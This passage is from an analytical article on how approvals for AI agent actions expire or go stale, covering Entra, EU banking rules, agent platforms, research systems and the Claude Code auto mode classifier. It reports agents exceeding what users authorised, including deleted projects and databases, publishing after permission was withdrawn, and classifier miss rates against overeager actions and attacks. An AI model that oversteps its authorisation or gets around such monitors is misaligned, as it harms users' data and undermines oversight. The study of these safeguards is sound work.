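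A company may still want a manager both to sign in and to approve the specific payment when the amount is large. Signing in first makes it less likely that someone else is using the manager's account, while approval requires the manager to see the payment and agree to it.

### Administrator roles that expire

Microsoft Entra, which many companies use to manage staff accounts, has an approval process closer to the one agents use. An employee who sometimes needs an administrator role can ask to activate it for a limited time, and the company can require someone else to approve the request.

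This process has two time limits. The first is a request timeout, which gives the approver 24 hours to answer. Microsoft doesn't let companies change it, and if nobody approves the request in time, the employee has to submit a new one. The second limit applies once the role is active, which is a standing grant. The company sets the maximum duration at between one and 24 hours. Microsoft's instructions don't explain either limit.

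If the activation period starts at approval, the two time limits can add up to 48 hours. An employee could ask for a role on Monday morning to fix a fault, get it on Tuesday morning and still have it on Wednesday morning, even if a colleague fixed the fault on Monday afternoon.

The role also allows more than the reason for granting it requires. A company can require the employee to enter a support ticket number, but Entra doesn't check the number against the ticketing system. Entra also doesn't restrict the role to the device the employee used to activate it, unless the company adds another policy. The 24-hour maximum limits how long the employee has the role's powers, but the approver doesn't approve each action the employee takes with them.

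Entra may also skip the second sign-in step at activation if the employee completed it earlier in the session. In that case, the activation is weak evidence of who is at the keyboard at that moment.

### When frequent sign-in prompts backfire

By default, Entra ends an ordinary sign-in after 90 days of inactivity, so someone who keeps using an Office app may never have to sign in again. NIST recommends a limit of one hour of inactivity at its middle level, so the two differ by a factor of 2,160. Other protections on the session may explain part of the gap. NIST allows longer limits where the session is tied to a particular device, and Entra ends a session early if the user changes their password, the device stops meeting company rules or an administrator disables the account.

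Microsoft argues that frequently asking for credentials "can backfire", because people who get used to typing them without thinking may type them into a fake prompt. The danger is different when a manager approves a stale payment, because that request is genuine but out of date. Both arguments depend on habituation, which the experiments on security warnings described earlier make plausible.

Microsoft says its research shows that the recommended settings suit most organisations, but gives no data. It also doesn't say how many more people fall for fake prompts when they sign in daily instead of every 90 days, which is the figure a company would need to compare the two intervals.

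A company can accidentally increase the number of prompts with Entra's "Remember multifactor authentication" setting, which lets users skip the second sign-in step for between one and 365 days. The setting reduces prompts in web browsers, but a value below 90 days increases them in Office apps, which would otherwise prompt users after 90 days of inactivity. When settings conflict, Entra applies the strictest.

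### From 90 to 180 days in the European Union

The most detailed public argument about a renewal interval concerns bank accounts. EU law requires customers to pass strong authentication, usually a two-factor sign-in, each time they view a payment account online. This includes access through an account information service, such as a budgeting app that collects balances from several banks. Checking every time would have made those apps nearly unusable, so from September 2019 banks could waive the check if the customer had passed it in the previous 90 days, but only for viewing the balance and recent transactions.

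Banks didn't have to offer the waiver. Some asked customers to authenticate every 90 days, some more often, and others every time. Customers with accounts at several banks had to renew each one separately, often on different dates. A customer with five banks had to renew about 20 times a year, even if every bank allowed the full 90 days.

In October 2021, the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts the technical rules, proposed requiring banks to apply the waiver when a customer used an account information service, and extending the interval to 180 days. The EBA explained its reasoning in its *Final Report on Draft RTS Amending the RTS on SCA&CSC* (2022), published after a four-week consultation that drew 1,278 responses. The European Commission then issued a regulation based on the draft.

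The EBA's main reason was that frequent authentication discouraged customers from using these services, which the law was supposed to encourage. It considered the risk acceptable because the apps could read only limited data, regulators supervised the providers, and a bank could demand authentication at any time if it had evidence of fraud. Customers could also withdraw their consent whenever they liked.

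Some respondents wanted to keep 90 days, arguing that a fraudster who got into an account could return repeatedly for six months and use details from it to impersonate the bank on the phone. Others wanted a year or more, or no renewal at all. The EBA replied that it couldn't abolish renewal without a change in the underlying law, and that 180 days struck a good balance. It didn't calculate that balance, and its impact assessment called the increase in fraud risk "insignificant" without giving fraud figures for either interval.

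The EBA's advisory group of banking stakeholders objected that no concrete evidence supported a change and that two years of experience was too little to judge by. It also worried about people who share a device, since the bank can't tell which of them is using the app.

Three trade associations representing the providers supplied the data on lost customers. One reported that up to 50% of customers abandoned the service every 90 days when they had to authenticate again. Another put the usual loss at 20% to 40%, and the third at 13% to 65%, depending on the type of business.

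If the loss at each renewal is 20% to 40%, between 13% and 41% of customers would remain after a year of 90-day renewals. With 180-day renewals and the same loss each time, between 36% and 64% would remain.

However, some respondents said customers were leaving because they no longer wanted the services. A customer who stopped opening a budgeting app in January might count as lost in March, when they ignore the renewal request. The 180-day interval would only postpone that loss, and the app would keep reading the account of someone who had forgotten about it. Expiry dates are partly meant to end access that nobody wants. The providers could have tested this explanation by checking how many of the lost customers had used the app in the week before the request, but the EBA's report contains no such figures.

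The third association also reported losses of nearly 100% where a bank required authentication for every access. The cause is clearer here, because cloud accounting software, for instance, collects transactions while the customer is away and nobody is there to authenticate. Even with patient users, an agent that works overnight would have the same problem if approvals expired quickly.

The longer interval also applies to people who sign in to their bank directly, although it remains optional for the bank in that case. The EBA hadn't found any particular problem with direct access, but it extended the interval so that banks and account information services could compete on equal terms, a reason unrelated to how quickly a sign-in goes out of date.

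The EU rules also separate authentication from consent. The customer's consent lets the app read the account until the customer withdraws it, while authentication confirms that the right person is using the service. The 180 days apply only to reading the account. EU law separately requires strong authentication when someone starts an electronic payment, so permission to read an account doesn't allow spending from it. A company could divide an agent's permissions similarly, granting long-term access to read invoices but requiring a new approval for each payment.

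### Agent platforms

Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex generally let users approve an action once, for the session or permanently. None of these options specifies a length of time. A session might last ten minutes, or several days if someone leaves a terminal open. Unless the harness adds a time limit, a session approval expires when the user closes the program, which has little to do with when the facts behind the approval change.

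Guidance for agent-building platforms covers timing in more detail, because these platforms are designed for reviewers who are somewhere else. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* tells developers to set a timeout on each request and to pass unanswered requests to another reviewer or a safe fallback, typically blocking the action. It lets developers choose the length of the timeout.

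AWS also covers standing grants, which it calls persistent trust grants. It recommends limiting each one to a specific command, resource or pattern of parameters, and advises against grants that cover every future operation of a type. It says riskier operations should either be ineligible or need confirming again "at a defined cadence", but doesn't suggest how often.

Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes approval gates that can wait for months or years without keeping the agent running. One example, an expense claim, times out after seven days. Another sends a reminder after four hours and alerts a manager after 24. Cloudflare recommends timeouts so that work doesn't wait forever, but doesn't explain the choice of seven days.

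| System | What the clock limits | Current value | Reason given | Evidence offered for the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sudo | How long it remembers a password (standing grant) | 5 minutes by default | Someone may find the computer unlocked | None |
| NIST, middle level | Signed-in session | 24 hours, or 1 hour inactive (recommended) | Confirm the person is still present | None |
| NIST, highest level | Signed-in session | 12 hours (required), or 15 minutes inactive (recommended) | Confirm the person is still present | None |
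| Entra role request | Wait for an answer (request timeout) | 24 hours, fixed | Not stated | None |
| Entra role activation | Use of the role (standing grant) | Maximum of 1 to 24 hours, set by the company | Not stated | None |
| Entra sign-in | Signed-in session | 90 days, rolling | Frequent prompts teach people to type passwords without thinking | Microsoft mentions its own research but gives no data |
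| EU account information | Time between strong authentications | 180 days | Less friction and more competition, at low risk | Customer losses reported by trade associations, no fraud figures |
| AWS guidance | Wait for an answer (request timeout) | Set by the developer | Agents stall when reviewers are unavailable | None |
| Cloudflare approval gate | Wait for an answer (request timeout) | 7 days in the example | Work shouldn't wait forever | None |

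### A limit on the wait but not on the answer

None of these time limits restricts how old a single-use approval can be at dispatch. The AWS and Cloudflare timeouts stop once the reviewer answers. In Cloudflare's expense example, the program processes the claim immediately after the answer, so the approval would normally be recent. But if a developer changed the last step to batch payments monthly, the approval could be four weeks old when the payment went out, and the seven-day timeout would not prevent this.

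As with the invoice, the facts can be older than the approval. The expense example checks the claim first, then waits for approval, then processes the claim without checking it again. If the manager answers on the sixth day, the program acts within moments of the approval but on a check from six days earlier. (The check in the example only confirms that the amount is above zero, which won't change. A developer who replaced it with a check on the vendor's status would have a problem.)

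AWS recommends saving the agent's reasoning, the data sources and the likely consequences before notifying the reviewer, so that the reviewer has enough information to decide. This can have a similar effect, because a reviewer who opens the saved copy two days later sees the facts as they were when the agent asked, unless the approval screen also fetches the current ones.

Cloudflare's Code Mode preserves even more old information. A model writes a program that calls tools, and the program pauses at any call that needs approval. After approval, Cloudflare's software reruns the program but takes the results of earlier calls from a log. Suppose the program looks up a vendor, finds it in good standing and asks to pay it. If the compliance team blocks the vendor during the pause, the rerun still uses the old result, and the payment goes through unless the payment system makes its own check.

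The age of an approval also matters when an action needs more than one approval. Cloudflare's example program for this case records when each person approved, but proceeds as soon as it has enough approvals, however old they are. If one manager approved a payment on 1 March and another on 29 March, the program would count both, even if the first manager would no longer agree.

Developers can add the missing limit themselves. The expense example already records the time of approval, so the program could refuse to continue if the approval were more than an hour old. That would stop the claim in the monthly batch, as long as the program checked the approval's age when the batch ran and not when the claim joined it. It wouldn't stop the claim that the manager approved on the sixth day, because that approval would be only seconds old. To stop that claim, the program would have to use the time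 of the original check, which the example also records but currently ignores.

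## Ending an approval when the facts change

A one-hour limit on the age of the facts would stop the expense claim that the manager approved on the sixth day, but it would also stop every other claim that had waited more than an hour, even if nothing had changed. A state-bound approval lapses when a recorded fact it depended on changes, so it can last for days if those facts stay the same.

### The procedure

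For the invoice, the software that controls the agent would do the following:

1. When the manager approves the payment at 10:05, it saves the facts behind the approval. These might be the amount, the vendor's status, the payment policy and the manager's authority to approve, each with a value or version number to compare later.
2. It watches for changes to those facts. The approval lapses at 10:30, when the compliance team blocks the vendor.
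3. Just before dispatch, it compares the saved facts with the current ones, in case it missed a change.
4. It prevents the facts from changing between that comparison and the payment.
5. If the facts are the same, it sends the payment without asking the manager again. If a relevant fact has changed, it holds the payment and makes a new request.

The recheck in step 3 would catch the block even without step 2, but only at dispatch. If the payment has to wait for a midnight run, watching for changes lets the manager learn of the block at 10:30 instead of the next morning.

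Databases have worked in a similar way for decades. In optimistic concurrency control, a method from a 1981 paper by Kung and Robinson, a transaction reads records and does its work without locking them. Before it writes anything, the database checks whether those records have changed and, if they have, restarts the transaction. *Authority at Commit Time* (Salas, 2026) adapts this method for agents, adding checks that the policy, the task, the model and its tools are still current.

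### The effect on requests

In the earlier example, 3.2% of single-use approvals with no expiry time went stale before dispatch. A state-bound approval would lapse only in those cases, so the reviewer would answer about 1.03 requests per action.

The table uses the same invented figures. Its last row is for software that records too few facts and misses one harmful change in five.

| | Requests per action | Wrong actions if the reviewer catches all drift | Wrong actions if the reviewer catches 13.6% of drift |
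|---|---|---|---|
| 15-minute window | 1.90 | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| State-bound approval, all harmful changes recorded | 1.03 | 0% | 2.8% |
| State-bound approval, four-fifths recorded | 1.03 | 0.6% | 2.9% |

With the careless reviewer, the state-bound approval removes nearly all the extra requests but prevents no more wrong actions than the time limit does. The software detects that the vendor is blocked and sends a new request to the manager, who approves the payment anyway. If company rules forbid paying blocked vendors, it would be better for the software to refuse the payment itself. If the decision needs a person, the new request can begin with what has changed.

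The reviewer may also take these repeat requests more seriously, because with the state-bound approval in this example every one follows a harmful change, compared with only about one in 40 under the 15-minute window. People tend to miss rare problems, so the reviewer could catch a larger share of harmful changes, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### An insurance payout

Bhadane and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles insurance claims. It can approve payouts below $5,000, but larger ones need a senior reviewer. The agent approves a claim at $4,800. Before the payment goes out, a revised estimate puts the loss at $7,200.

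In this design, a controller keeps a log of events that can be added to but not edited. When the agent approves the claim, the controller records every input to the decision, including the amount, the $5,000 threshold and the version of the policy. The new estimate changes one of those inputs, so the approval lapses. The controller decides again using the new amount, sends the claim to a senior reviewer and holds the payment. After the review, the controller checks all the requirements again before it allows the payment.

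A much simpler rule, checking at dispatch that the amount is below $5,000, would also have caught this. The two designs differ if the estimate rises to $7,200 and then returns to $4,800. The simple rule would allow the payment, but the controller would require a new decision because returning to the old value doesn't restore the old approval. The extra decision is probably worthwhile when an estimate has risen by half and fallen back.

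In another of their examples, a senior underwriter reviews three exceptions to an insurer's guidelines and approves a policy. An inspector then reports a fourth exception. Software that had recorded only the original three would keep the approval in force, because those haven't changed. To end the approval, the software must also have recorded that there were no other exceptions.

Bhadane and colleagues tested the controller on 42 scripted cases that they had written. In 15 cases, a later event invalidated an approval. The controller held 14 of those actions before dispatch. It had sent the other action while the approval was still valid, but the facts changed before the outside system finished, so the controller could only compensate for the effect afterwards.

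They compared this with a controller that decides once and never rechecks. Of 23 actions that should not have gone ahead, that controller let 15 take effect and theirs let one. Their controller also passed more of the 43 proposed actions to a human reviewer, 14 instead of five.

The researchers wrote both the cases and the rules, and they designed the other controller so that it couldn't notice a change after approval, so the comparison could hardly have come out differently. They acknowledge that a system that rechecked its policy at dispatch could catch many of the same changes. The replay is useful evidence that the controller follows its design, but it doesn't measure how often approvals go stale at a real insurer or how much the controller would add to a simple recheck.

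### The last moment before dispatch

Even a recheck leaves a small gap between the check and the action. If the software checks the vendor at 10:45:00 and sends the payment two seconds later, the compliance team could block the vendor in between. A developer describes this gap in *Dealing with Authorization/Execution Drift (TOCTOU) in long-running workflows*, a thread on the user forum for the workflow software Temporal. The developer recommends doing the check and the action in one step, and having the system that carries out the action enforce the condition. The agent would in effect tell the payment system to pay only if the vendor's record is still at version 12.

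EffectMatch, the system that Zhang and colleagues built around invoice 4711, uses a database to do this. The approval becomes a signed licence for one execution of one task. It lists the change the application has approved, the state of the task at the time, the plan, the policy and an expiry time. If the task's state changes, the licence becomes invalid. The software locks the relevant database tables, makes the change provisionally and examines the result. It then makes the change permanent or undoes it before releasing the tables.

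The lock works because it lasts only milliseconds. If the software had locked the vendor's record from 10:05 to 10:45, the compliance team couldn't have blocked the vendor until then.

EffectMatch examines the result, so it can catch effects that nobody approved. For example, marking an invoice as paid might also cause the database to create a notification. EffectMatch would find the notification and undo both changes.

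Most of the published tests concern this second function. The researchers ran 206 business tasks three times each and compared the results with earlier correct runs. EffectMatch kept all 618 correct results. When the researchers made the agent's calls omit or repeat a change, EffectMatch saved no incorrect results, whereas running the calls directly saved 354 after omissions and 138 after repeats. These are good results for detecting wrong outcomes, but they provide little evidence about stale approvals.

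Other tests come closer. In 45 runs, the proposed change was right but the approval belonged to a different execution. EffectMatch rejected all 45, while a version that no longer tied the approval to its execution and starting state accepted them all. The researchers also report that EffectMatch rejected stale and reused approvals in a set of 80 linked-task cases. The checks typically added about 1 millisecond to a simple local task, but also checking the database's configuration raised the typical time for another operation from 13 to 29 milliseconds.

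A single lock can't cover facts in separate systems, so Santos-Grueiro proposes a reservation. The approval system confirms that the approval still stands and issues a reservation for one exact action, which the other system uses up as it carries out the action. If the manager withdraws the approval after the approval system issues the reservation, the reservation still works until it expires. With a 30-second reservation, the other system can therefore act on a withdrawn approval for up to 30 seconds, plus any error in the two systems' clocks.

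Santos-Grueiro also used coding tasks to test checking permission in the same step as the action. Three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, had to fix a bug and then publish the code. Partway through, without telling the agent, the experimenter withdrew permission to publish to the live system. When the publishing service didn't check permission, the models published to the live system in all 12 runs. When it checked permission in the same step as publishing, none of the 12 attempts reached the live system. In 11 of those runs, the agent then published to a test system, the fallback named in its instructions. Blocking an action when the agent attempts it therefore doesn't have to end the agent's work, at least when the agent has been told what else it may do.

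### Why a clock is still useful

*Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, combines a 15-minute expiry on approvals with checks that the facts haven't changed. In the example, software prepares a makeup quiz for one student and asks a person to approve it. The approval works only once and includes a digital fingerprint of the exact request, so changing the questions or the opening time invalidates it. Just before publishing, the software checks that nobody has attempted the quiz, that it isn't already published and that the student is still the only recipient. If any check fails, the software stops and prepares a new request.

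The 15-minute limit helps with changes those checks don't cover. Suppose the software has to wait until evening to publish the quiz, and in the afternoon the university grants the student extra time. The questions, recipient and number of attempts haven't changed, so without an expiry time the software would publish the quiz with the wrong closing time. Because the approval has expired, the software has to ask the instructor again, which gives them a chance to notice the error.

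The slides don't explain why the limit is 15 minutes. A time limit can usually be longer if it only needs to cover unrecorded changes. In the earlier standing-grant example, the best window was 54 minutes with a perfect reviewer. If state checks immediately catch four-fifths of harmful changes, the formula gives a window √5 times as long, or about two hours. If they catch 99%, it gives nine hours.

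*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) also uses both methods. Its approval record contains a validity period, the session, the task and the policy version. If the agent retries, the software must refer to the same human decision, so that one approval cannot produce several authorisations.

### Sessions and side effects

An expiry time and a session limit guard against different risks. An approval with a one-hour expiry and no session limit would still be valid if the user closed the program and started a different task ten minutes later. With only a session limit, an approval could stay valid for days if the terminal were left open.

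In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) built an approval token for Claude Code. Software uses a secret key to compute the token from seven details: the approver, the agent, the session, the tool, the tool's input, the scope of the approval and the expiry time. If the agent's next action doesn't match those details, the software blocks it.

In all 20 runs of one test, Claude Code let the agent use a permission supposedly granted in an earlier session. When Wang replayed the recorded actions with the token in place, the token blocked all 20, and it did the same in three new live runs. However, Wang made up the earlier session's identifier and never recorded a real approval being reused in another session. The test shows that the token rejects a mismatch, as designed, but not how often people would object to the reuse. Someone who chose a permanent permission rule may have wanted it to carry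 over.

The token was much less useful against side effects. In another test, the user had approved one exact command, which saves a set of changes to a project's history. A script in the project ran automatically before each save and added every changed file, including a file of notes that the user hadn't meant to include. The notes were saved in nine of 20 runs without the token and in eight with it. The token blocked the ninth run only because the agent had added another command to the end of the approved one. In the other eight, the command matched the approval exactly, so the token didn't block it.

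Wang points out that rechecking the facts at dispatch wouldn't have helped either, because the script was already there when the user gave approval. The approval was a mistake from the start. Software that had recorded the project's scripts could have detected a script added after the approval. Examining the result before accepting it, as EffectMatch does, might catch both cases, but only if the approval listed the files to save.

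### Choosing which facts to record

Someone has to decide which facts an approval depends on, and they will probably miss some. For example, a customer might return the goods on an invoice, but the return might be recorded only in a warehouse system that the approval software doesn't check. Facts that the software does record can also reach it late. If the compliance team decides at 10:30 to block a vendor but doesn't enter the block until 11:00, a check at 10:45 will still pass.

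Recording more facts as a precaution can bring back the extra requests if the list is too broad. Suppose the software treats any change to a vendor's record as relevant, and about every 10 minutes someone edits a phone number or a note in it. With an average wait of 20 minutes, two in three approvals would lapse before dispatch, and the manager would answer three requests per payment on average, compared with 1.90 under the 15-minute clock.

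To measure a version of this problem, Bhadane and colleagues wrote five more cases, each with 10 to 20 irrelevant events after an approval. A controller that treated every change to the case as relevant made 74 new decisions and needlessly invalidated five approvals. Their own controller made no new decisions and invalidated no approvals needlessly. But they had told it in advance which facts mattered, so the test doesn't show that anyone could draw up such a list for a real business.

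Even a relevant fact can change in a way that doesn't matter. In one of the 42 original cases, the amount changed but stayed within the same approval limit, and the controller held the action anyway. The researchers count this as an unnecessary hold, but in practice that depends on what the approver agreed to. A manager who approved a £1,200 payment hasn't necessarily agreed to £4,000, even if company rules allow both. The request could cover any amount up to £1,250, so small corrections wouldn't need another approval.

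Dividing an approval into parts can also reduce the number of approval requests. The Texas lecture includes an exercise in which software is about to publish grades for 120 students and one score changes after approval. If the approval depends on a fingerprint of the whole file, it lapses for everyone, and the instructor has to approve 119 unchanged grades again. If the software records each grade separately, only the changed grade needs a new approval. But if the instructor approved the grades because the class average looked right, or if the scores are on a curve, a change to one might affect the rest.

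Salas tested this kind of division on a made-up process for adding a new vendor. When the tax rules changed partway through, the software repeated the tax check and kept the completed legal check. In a longer version, it kept the security check as well. It did this in all three runs of each version, but Salas had written the process and specified which checks depended on which rules.

Some systems can't hold a change for inspection or make it conditional on other facts. An email provider, for example, can't take back a message if a fact changes while it is being sent. When Zhang and colleagues tested EffectMatch with GitHub, EffectMatch reread each issue after editing it and stopped any dependent work if the title was wrong, but it left the edit in place. For an irreversible action in a system like this, a recheck can shorten the gap between checking the facts and acting, but can't remove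 it.

All these checks also assume that the agent has no other way to act. In another of Salas's tests, a central service authorised 18 actions while software with its own credentials carried out eight more directly. The service's records were consistent but did not include those eight. A separate program found all eight within about an eighth of a second by comparing the records with the target system's log, but by then the actions had taken effect.

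## Asking less often without extending the window

State-bound approvals can remove most repeat requests, but each new action may still need its own approval. A coding agent can ask dozens of times in one session, and a user who tires of this can easily grant permission that never expires.

According to Anthropic, 49.5% of people actively using Claude Code from the command line in June 2026 had written a rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can also delete files or send data. If those are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one. At some point, 62% had switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands,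 and 25% of interactive sessions began with prompts off.

These counts don't show why people did it. Someone might allow all Python programs because they work on a spare machine that holds nothing important. But the share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, so the habit isn't limited to a few reckless people.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyzes 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or of flaws that could let them. The user's review was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do (a few reports had both problems). One Cursor user turned off delete protection just so the agent could clear out duplicate files. The protection stayed off after that job, and the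 agent later deleted 90% of the project.

People post about disasters and not about uneventful sessions, so 80 in 290 doesn't measure the risk of switching prompts off. Harness failures also contributed to 218 of the reported incidents, and model errors to 168.

A company that shortens its approval window should allow for users who respond by switching prompts off. In the earlier standing-grant example with a perfect reviewer, a two-hour window costs $6.00 an hour and a 54-minute window costs $4.47. Suppose that with prompts off, nobody notices a harmful change until the end of an eight-hour day. Each harmful change then does harm for four hours on average, which brings the cost to $20 an hour. The shorter window loses its advantage if it leads about one user in ten to switch prompts off.

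Products offer no principled way to narrow these permissions again, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*. A harness could make each saved rule expire, but a user tired of prompts would probably renew it without thinking. It may be better to send fewer approval requests.

### Approving a plan

An agent can ask for approval of a whole plan and then carry out the steps without asking again. Claude Code has a plan mode, which the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends for analysis and design before execution. The person decides what the agent should do and roughly how. Users seem to think about this decision, since they reject plans far more often than prompts to approve single actions.

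Once the work starts, nobody checks whether each step matches the plan or how the agent handles anything the plan left out. A plan to pay March's invoices may not mention what to do if the same invoice arrives twice. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* argues that a user can't specify every permission in advance, because new sub-goals and changing conditions force the agent to replan during the work. The agent must then either ask again or treat the old approval as covering the new step.

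Drift affects later steps most because more time has passed since the approval. If the facts behind a step change once every 10 hours on average, as in the earlier example, the chance that they have changed is 0.8% five minutes after approval and 18% after two hours. A manager who approves a plan with 20 payments has in effect issued a standing grant for as long as the job takes. The plan can reduce this risk by stating conditions, such as paying each invoice only if the vendor is still in good standing. Something then has to check the condition before each payment, and it's safer if that isn't the agent.

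### Confining the agent

A sandbox is an environment that limits what an agent's commands can reach. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) describes the one in Claude Code, which isolates commands from the network and much of the file system. Claude Code can write only to the folder where the user started it and its subfolders. The user decides where the boundary lies and answers any requests to cross it.

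Anthropic has reported that this reduces the number of prompts by 84%, and *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeats that figure.

However, nobody checks what happens inside the boundary. Among the file-damage reports where the extent of the harm was clear, 42% involved harm outside the agent's project. The rest involved damage only to project files, which a sandboxed agent can usually still change.

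Sandboxes also block legitimate work, such as building a program or running its tests. Some harnesses then offer to rerun the failed command without the sandbox. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that repeated offers push users to disable the sandbox altogether, so sandboxing can lead to the same problem as repeated approval requests.

The boundary stays the same while its contents change. A folder might hold only test data on Monday and the sole copy of a customer list on Wednesday. The boundary can also be wrong for the task from the start. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* describes a Replit agent that deleted a production database during development work in July 2025 because its configuration let it write to production systems.

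A sandbox helps little with invoices, because a payment has to leave it to be useful, but it suits work whose effects can stay on one machine for a while. For such work, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* proposes holding back every change until the user reviews them all at the end. Its file system, YoloFS, keeps the agent's changes apart from the real files, shows the user what the agent added, altered or deleted, and then applies or discards the changes. It still requires the user's approval before the agent opens sensitive files, because nobody can undo the agent's having read a password.

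YoloFS shortens the gap between approval and dispatch because the agent has already done the work when the user approves it. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and YoloFS held the changes from the other three for the user to review. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as agents without it and needed fewer interactions with the user. But users may not read the final list of changes carefully after a long session.

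### Learning from past decisions

Software can also predict which requests a person would grant. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people to decide what data an imagined assistant could share in areas such as health, finance and entertainment. They then built a model that predicts a person's decisions from that person's earlier ones and those of people with similar preferences.

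The model agreed with the participants 85.1% of the time. Without any history for a person, it agreed 66.9% of the time, and decisions from one to four earlier queries improved on that by 10.8%. Its accuracy rose to 94.4% when it decided only the cases where it was confident, so a company could let it decide those and send the rest to the person. The paper's wording leaves unclear whether the model would then decide 74.1% of cases or leave 74.1% undecided, so the person could get either about 26 or about 74 of every 100 requests.

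Accuracy here means agreement with the user, even when the user is wrong, and the researchers found that participants often allowed too much or too little. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, so a model that approved everything would match them 97% of the time. If those users were approving without checking, the model would keep approving unchecked actions for them.

The study covers access to data, not actions such as payments. Participants' preferences were consistent during the study, but that is weak evidence that they would decide the same way a year later, and a user who receives fewer requests has fewer chances to show a change of mind. The facts can change too. If a model had learned that the manager always pays a certain vendor, it would have approved the 10:45 payment.

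### Screening with a classifier

With automated screening, software checks each risky action and leaves only some of them to a person. Auto mode in Claude Code is a well-documented example. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes how it sorts actions:

- Actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, go ahead. So do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow.
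- Edits to files in the project folder go ahead, because the user can review them later in the project's version history.
- A classifier, itself a language model, judges everything else, including shell commands and web requests.

Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let an agent run any code, since the most dangerous commands would otherwise skip the classifier. The rules stay in the user's settings and apply again when the user leaves auto mode.

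The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removes the results because they may contain planted instructions. Removing the results also hides most drift from the classifier. If an agent looked up the vendor at 10:44 and found the block, the classifier's input would include the lookup but not the block. Anthropic has since added a few facts to that input, such as whether a code project has unsaved work that a command might discard.

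The classifier's quick first pass flags doubtful actions, and a slower second pass reasons about those actions. If the second pass also flags an action, Claude Code blocks it and tells the agent why, and the agent usually finds a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. On ordinary work at Anthropic, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, 20 blocks would take about 5,000 harmless actions, so a user could go for hours without an approval request.

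Auto mode became the default on most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, it has been the starting mode in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan since version 2.1.283. On 22 October, Anthropic said auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week for Pro, Max and Team plans, and that Enterprise administrators would get notice before their organisations switched. Users can still choose another mode, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

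### Miss rates of 17% and 81%

Anthropic reported in March that the classifier missed 17% of "overeager" actions, in which an agent went beyond what the user had authorised while trying to help. The figure comes from 52 real actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, and the sample leaves out any overeager actions that nobody noticed.

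In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but treated something in the conversation as consent. For instance, a user's request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's approval of a similar action earlier in the session as covering the new one, in effect turning a single-use approval into a standing one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of each rewording outweighed its benefits.

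In April, Ji and colleagues tested auto mode on 128 requests written to have a clear aim but a vague target, extent or risk. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a computing cluster that also runs jobs with similar names. A fixed rule determined which targets the user had authorised. The agent attempted 253 changes, of which 142 went beyond what the user had authorised, and auto mode let 115 of those through.

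| Test | Unauthorised actions missed | Harmless or authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first pass only | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Anthropic, both passes | 17% (of 52) | 0.4% (of 10,000) |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 81.0% (of 142) | 19.8% (of 111) |
| Ji and colleagues, actions the classifier judged | 70.3% (of 91) | 31.9% (of 69) |

Part of the 81% comes from file edits, which never reach the classifier and account for 51 of the 115 misses. For example, auto mode might block a command to cancel somebody else's job but let the agent remove the same job from the file that listed it. The test may exaggerate this problem, because its simulated systems kept their records in the project folder. On a real cluster, editing a local list usually wouldn't cancel anything. But some companies control servers through project files, and the gap would matter for them.

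The classifier also missed 64 of the 91 unauthorised actions that it did judge. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because Anthropic sampled everyday sessions, while they deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets next to each other. To tell such targets apart, the classifier would often need to know who owns a job or which tickets it belongs to, and that information is in the results that Anthropic removes. Miss rates depend heavily on how hard the cases are, which is also why the same classifier missed only 11% of the plainly dangerous commands in Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers.

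If an agent oversteps once in 1,000 actions, one overstep gets through about every 5,900 actions at a 17% miss rate and about every 1,200 at an 81% miss rate. Someone who gives vague instructions on a system shared with colleagues should expect a figure closer to the second.

The stress test has its own weaknesses. It used one agent model and ran each request once. A language model labelled the actions, although a person who checked 50 of them agreed with the model on 44. Anthropic's August post doesn't mention the test.

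To see how often users are harmed, which neither miss rate measures, Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. Outside testers have also got attacks past the classifier, and Anthropic has strengthened it in response.

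For ambiguous requests, a better classifier may not be enough. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* argues that sometimes only the user has the missing information, so no model could infer it. Ji and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm risky actions instead of blocking them. The user would receive a few more requests, but these would be questions that only the user can answer.

### The same command with a different effect

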